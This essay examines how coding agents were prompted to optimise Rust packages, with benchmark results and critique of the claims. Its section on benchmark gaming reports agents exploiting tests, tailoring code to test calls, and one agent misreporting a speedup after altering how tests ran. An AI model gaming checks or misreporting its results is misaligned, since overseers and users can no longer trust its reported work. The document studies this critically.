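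Woolf had tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn, and it wrote overlong notebooks. He tested Opus 4.5 on a script that collects the details of every video on a YouTube channel. He had written one by hand in 2021, so he could judge the result. The new script worked the first time, on up to 20,000 videos, and he thought it was more robust than his own, though it also printed his secret access key in its log. He went on to harder projects in Rust, including a music composer and a physics simulator that both run in a text terminal.

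Woolf also asked Opus 4.5 to draft an AGENTS.md file, a long list of standing rules that an agent reads before starting work. The file plays much the same role as the system prompt in his second run. He then added some preferences based on earlier failures with agents. He suspects that this file may be the main difference between people who get good results from agents and people who don't. He began using the file and the new model at about the same time, so his account doesn't show how much each contributed.

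Other evidence does point to a better model. GSO, a benchmark of 102 tasks, gives an agent real software as it was before a programmer made it faster. According to Epoch AI's *GSO* page, the agent succeeds if it achieves at least 95% of the programmer's speedup. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* results, Sonnet 4.5 succeeds on 15% of tasks and Opus 4.5 on 28%. GSO (2025) reported that Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. The gain over Sonnet 4.5 is large for about two months, but well short of the "order of magnitude" by which Woolf thought Opus 4.5 beat earlier models. His impression was common. Willison (2026), in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, a note with the same title as Woolf's post, placed the post in a genre about agents that "got good in November".

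### How Woolf remembered the 2025 test

Looking back, Woolf wrote that the bare request had made Claude's code more convoluted and added features, while commands to optimise had made it faster but much less readable. The measurements only partly support this. The bare request also led to a 100x speedup, slightly more than the 95x of the corrected program in the second run, and the explicit instructions produced the shorter code. Some of that code was hard to read, but its worst fault, which he doesn't mention, was that three of the five programs gave wrong answers.

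Programmers warn against premature optimisation because it makes code harder to maintain for the sake of speed that nobody may need. Woolf reasoned that people who work with agents already accept a hazy understanding of their code, so a loss of readability matters less to them. He therefore asked whether it now made sense to have agents optimise a program repeatedly, solely to reduce its benchmark times, provided the benchmarks represented typical use.

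That hazy understanding became a problem when an upgrade to the physics simulator's physics library made the program crash. Woolf traced the errors to the library, but because an agent had written all the code, he could not build a small example that isolated the fault for the library's developers.

### The new procedure

Woolf's first test case was UMAP, an algorithm that reduces data with many columns to a few dimensions so that a person can plot it. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write it from scratch in Rust. He then started further projects for other algorithms, each with the same sequence of eight prompts. They told the agent to:

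1. Write the package, then write benchmarks with data sizes typical of real use.
2. Tidy the code and look for further optimisations.
3. Find weaknesses in extreme cases, and for each one propose a solution and estimate its effect.
4. Use these findings to bring every benchmark down to 60% of its running time, and repeat until the times stop improving, without tailoring the code to the benchmark inputs.
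5. Meet the same target again by adapting the code to the data and the processor's cores.
6. Make the package usable from Python.
7. Write matching benchmarks in Python and a script that compares the package with an existing one.
8. Bring the output closer to that of a trusted implementation. (This prompt also accused the agent of possibly having cheated to gain speed.)

The target in the fourth and fifth prompts is inconsistent. Woolf asks for "60% or quicker (1.4x faster)", but a program that needs 60% of the time is 1.67 times as fast, and one that is 1.4 times as fast needs about 71% of the time. Meeting the target twice would give a speedup of about 2.8x using the 60% figure, or about 2x using the 1.4x figure. He reports that the procedure consistently gave at least 2x to 3x, which fits either figure.

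The new procedure would have caught most of what went wrong in January 2025, when Woolf had to find the faults himself. Running the code would have revealed the crashes, and timing it would have shown that the speedup fell from 59x to 9.1x when Claude added separate processes. Comparing the results with those of the slow first program would have exposed the wrong digit sums.

### Two agents in turn

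Woolf was not satisfied with a 2x or 3x speedup, because he thought another package was worth publishing only if it was the fastest available. So he had two agents work on the same code. Codex cut the benchmarks' running times to 60% of what they had been, and Opus then had to cut the new times to 60% again. Finally, Opus made the output as close as possible to that of a trusted implementation, without slowing any benchmark by more than 5%.

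Woolf found that Codex often made the code 1.5 to 2 times as fast and that Opus then sped it up by an even larger factor. Two of his earlier Rust packages, one that draws icons and one that draws word clouds, became six times as fast in total.

He did not test whether a second session with the first model would have done as well. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *PERFOPT-Bench*, with newer versions of both agents. One agent optimised a program and summarised what it had tried, and then a fresh session continued from the modified code and the summary. The fresh session used the same agent in four of the eight trials and the other agent in the rest. The code became faster in all eight, by factors between 1.02 and 2.48.

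Changing agents made no clear difference, but which agent came second did matter. The second session always gained at least 1.38x with Opus and at most 1.35x with Codex, which fits Woolf's experience. However, the experiment had only eight trials on two programs and no comparison with a single longer session. Results also varied a lot between runs. On one of the two programs, Claude Code with Opus had reached 23x in the main experiment, but its first sessions here reached only 1.65x and 2.39x.

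### The results

Woolf tested the finished packages on his MacBook Pro's processor and compared them with established Rust and Python libraries. HDBSCAN finds groups of similar items in data, and gradient-boosted trees make predictions by adding up the results of many small decision trees.

| Algorithm | Speed against a Rust library | Speed against a Python library |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 2–10x (fast-umap) | 9–30x (umap) |
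| HDBSCAN | 23–100x (hdbscan) | 3–10x (hdbscan) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.1–1.5x (treeboost) | 24–42x to fit, 1–5x to predict (xgboost) |

These are much harder to beat than the beginner's program of 2025, because experts wrote the demanding parts of the Python libraries in fast compiled languages. Woolf also says that his packages' output matched theirs within a set tolerance. The narrow win over treeboost deserves less weight. At first treeboost was four times as fast as the agents' version, so Woolf told Opus 4.6 to keep optimising until his package won every benchmark, and it did. Because the agent was optimising for those benchmarks, the win is weak evidence of how the two packages would compare on other data.

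Woolf expected readers to doubt these figures, so he published a simpler package, nndex, which they could check. It searches a collection of vectors (lists of numbers that can represent texts or images) for the ones most similar to a given vector. This mostly requires computing dot products, which multiply two lists number by number and add up the results. NumPy computes these with BLAS, a family of routines that specialists have tuned for decades. At first, the agents' code matched NumPy's speed. After Opus added BLAS to nndex as well, the package found the same matches as NumPy and ran single queries 1 to 5 times as fast on macOS. NumPy was still faster on Windows and Linux, where nndex did not yet use BLAS.

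Woolf argued that code faster than anything in existence can't be a copy and "must be an original approach". It is reasonable to infer that such code isn't a copy, but a program can also be faster because it combines known techniques or handles fewer cases than a mature library does.

He held back the other packages because machine-learning code needs more testing, and planned to include them in rustlearn, a Rust counterpart to the Python library scikit-learn. He appears not to have released it by July 2026. In *Codex*, a page of his posts about that agent, Woolf (2026) mentions only "ambitious" projects that he would describe another time. An existing Rust package named rustlearn is another programmer's work and was last updated in 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The largest speedups in the table therefore rest on Woolf's own measurements of code he had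 not published. He also reports no new attempt at the digit-sum problem in his February post, so it can't show how the newer models would have done on the original test.

### The prompt in mid-2026

Woolf kept revising his instructions. In a Hacker News comment from mid-2026, posted under the username minimaxir, he shared the version he was then using. The agent must measure the speed and accuracy of the existing code before changing anything. It must then make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast, while losing no more than 5% in accuracy or a similar measure, and continue until the times stop improving and it has run out of ideas. It must never "hack the benchmarks" or bring in a similar implementation from another Rust package.

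The prompt begins by forbidding "ANY regressions", which contradicts the 5% allowance. The allowance could also compound if the agent measured a new starting point each time Woolf used the prompt. After five uses, the minimum speedup would be about 2.5x, but the code could lose up to 23% of its original accuracy.

Woolf had recently added a paragraph to the prompt that warns that traditional approaches "WILL fail" and encourages the agent to invent new algorithms. He says it brought further speedups after he thought the code could get no faster. Like "write better code", the paragraph contains no information about the program, so vague encouragement may still have some use when an agent can measure the results. But Woolf reports no comparison with a session that continued without the paragraph, and he admits that the prompt has flaws.

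### Fast only on the benchmark

An agent with a numerical target can reach it without making the program faster in ordinary use. Woolf describes two ways this can happen without deliberate cheating. The program may cache an answer from one test and reuse it in the next, so the later test no longer times the full calculation. Or the agent may run several benchmarks at once on the same computer, so they compete for the processor and distort each other's times. He added rules against both to his AGENTS.md file.

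His digit-sum problem would have been easy to game with a program that one reader had jokingly proposed, which always returns 95,931. If an agent compared that program with a trusted one on a hundred random lists, the two would have about a 99% chance of agreeing on every list. A list without the number 3,999 would show that the program is wrong, but someone would have to think of including one.

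In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the software engineer Dan Luu describes a larger case from later in 2026. He had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol spend a month building a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The agent could measure its progress on rebar, a large public benchmark, but Luu told it not to tailor the engine to those tests. The agent eventually reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as Rust's standard one.

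Luu then tried a held-out benchmark, a set of tests that the agent had not used. The engine was ten times slower than Rust's on the tests it finished, and on others it took so long that he gave up waiting. When he told the agent that he was also judging it on held-out tests, the agent improved the engine to 2.4 times slower than Rust's. The original 1.4x figure on rebar was also wrong because the agent had changed how the tests ran, and the corrected figure was 1.5x. Luu wrote the post quickly and warns that other numbers in it may be wrong, but his main finding doesn't depend on exact figures.

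Other researchers have found the same behaviour. Shetty and Jain (2025) report that up to 30% of a model's attempts at GSO tasks exploited the tests in ways that correctness checks missed, although the prompt Epoch AI reproduces includes an instruction not to over-optimise for the example inputs. Cui and colleagues rejected several apparent speedups of more than 100x. In one case, the agent had studied how the test program called the code and tailored the code to those calls.

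Woolf's ban on gaming the benchmarks therefore offers limited protection. His final comparison with a trusted library is a stronger check because it can detect a program that gets its speed from wrong answers, though not one that gives correct answers everywhere and is fast only on the benchmark data. The steps he published include no held-out benchmark, so some of his speedups may be smaller on other people's data.

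### How well agents optimise real software

Scores on GSO kept rising after Opus 4.5. Stanford AIMS Lab lists GPT-5.5 at 40% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 44%, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. The list does not yet include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which may well do better.

The scores are less exact than they look. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the human programmers' improvements on four types of cloud computer. Only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks met the benchmark's own requirements every time. The models' ranking also depends on how a benchmark measures success. GPT-5 came seventh of eight models on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark that gives partial credit but on which a few very bad results lower a model's score sharply.

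Chen and colleagues then looked at ten agents' attempts at each of the 450 tasks from the two benchmarks that had held up. At least one agent matched or beat the human programmer on 384 tasks, and at least one produced correct code that ran faster than the original on 449. No single agent did this well, and choosing the best of ten attempts requires reliable measurements. Still, the results suggest that agents can usually find a real improvement, and that the harder part is improving the code as much as an expert would.

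Agents can also beat experts when the goal is clear. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes how the engineer Jamie Brandon practised on a public optimisation test that Anthropic had once used in hiring. Claude continued from Brandon's solution and got a much better result. Anthropic later offered Brandon a job. Luu still finds current models poor at designing experiments, including the benchmarks that measure whether they have succeeded.

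### What the human still does

In January 2025, Woolf thought using an LLM's ideas required a strong engineering background. In the Hacker News discussion he opened as minimaxir (2026), one reader similarly credited his new results to guidance from "someone who knows Rust". But Woolf says he isn't very proficient in Rust. He knew what the algorithms should produce and which established libraries to compare them with, and he had spent five years testing software without seeing its code.

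That experience helped him find faults the agents had missed. He had told Opus to draw icons with a text-drawing library he remembered as fast. When he saw straight edges where large icons should have had curves, he suggested another library in case the first was the cause. Opus confirmed the problem and made the change. Opus could not see the music composer running, so Woolf clicked around the screen and described the many errors he found, which Opus fixed easily. He still had to notice the problems, but he no longer had to repair the code himself, as he had to with the Numba crashes.

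Luu also had to decide what counted as an improvement. He knew almost nothing about regex engines and could not judge which tests represented ordinary use, but he had a record of the searches that Codex had run on his computer with ripgrep, a text-search tool. An agent optimised the engine for some of those searches, and Luu found that the optimised engine was 2% faster than standard ripgrep on others he had held back.
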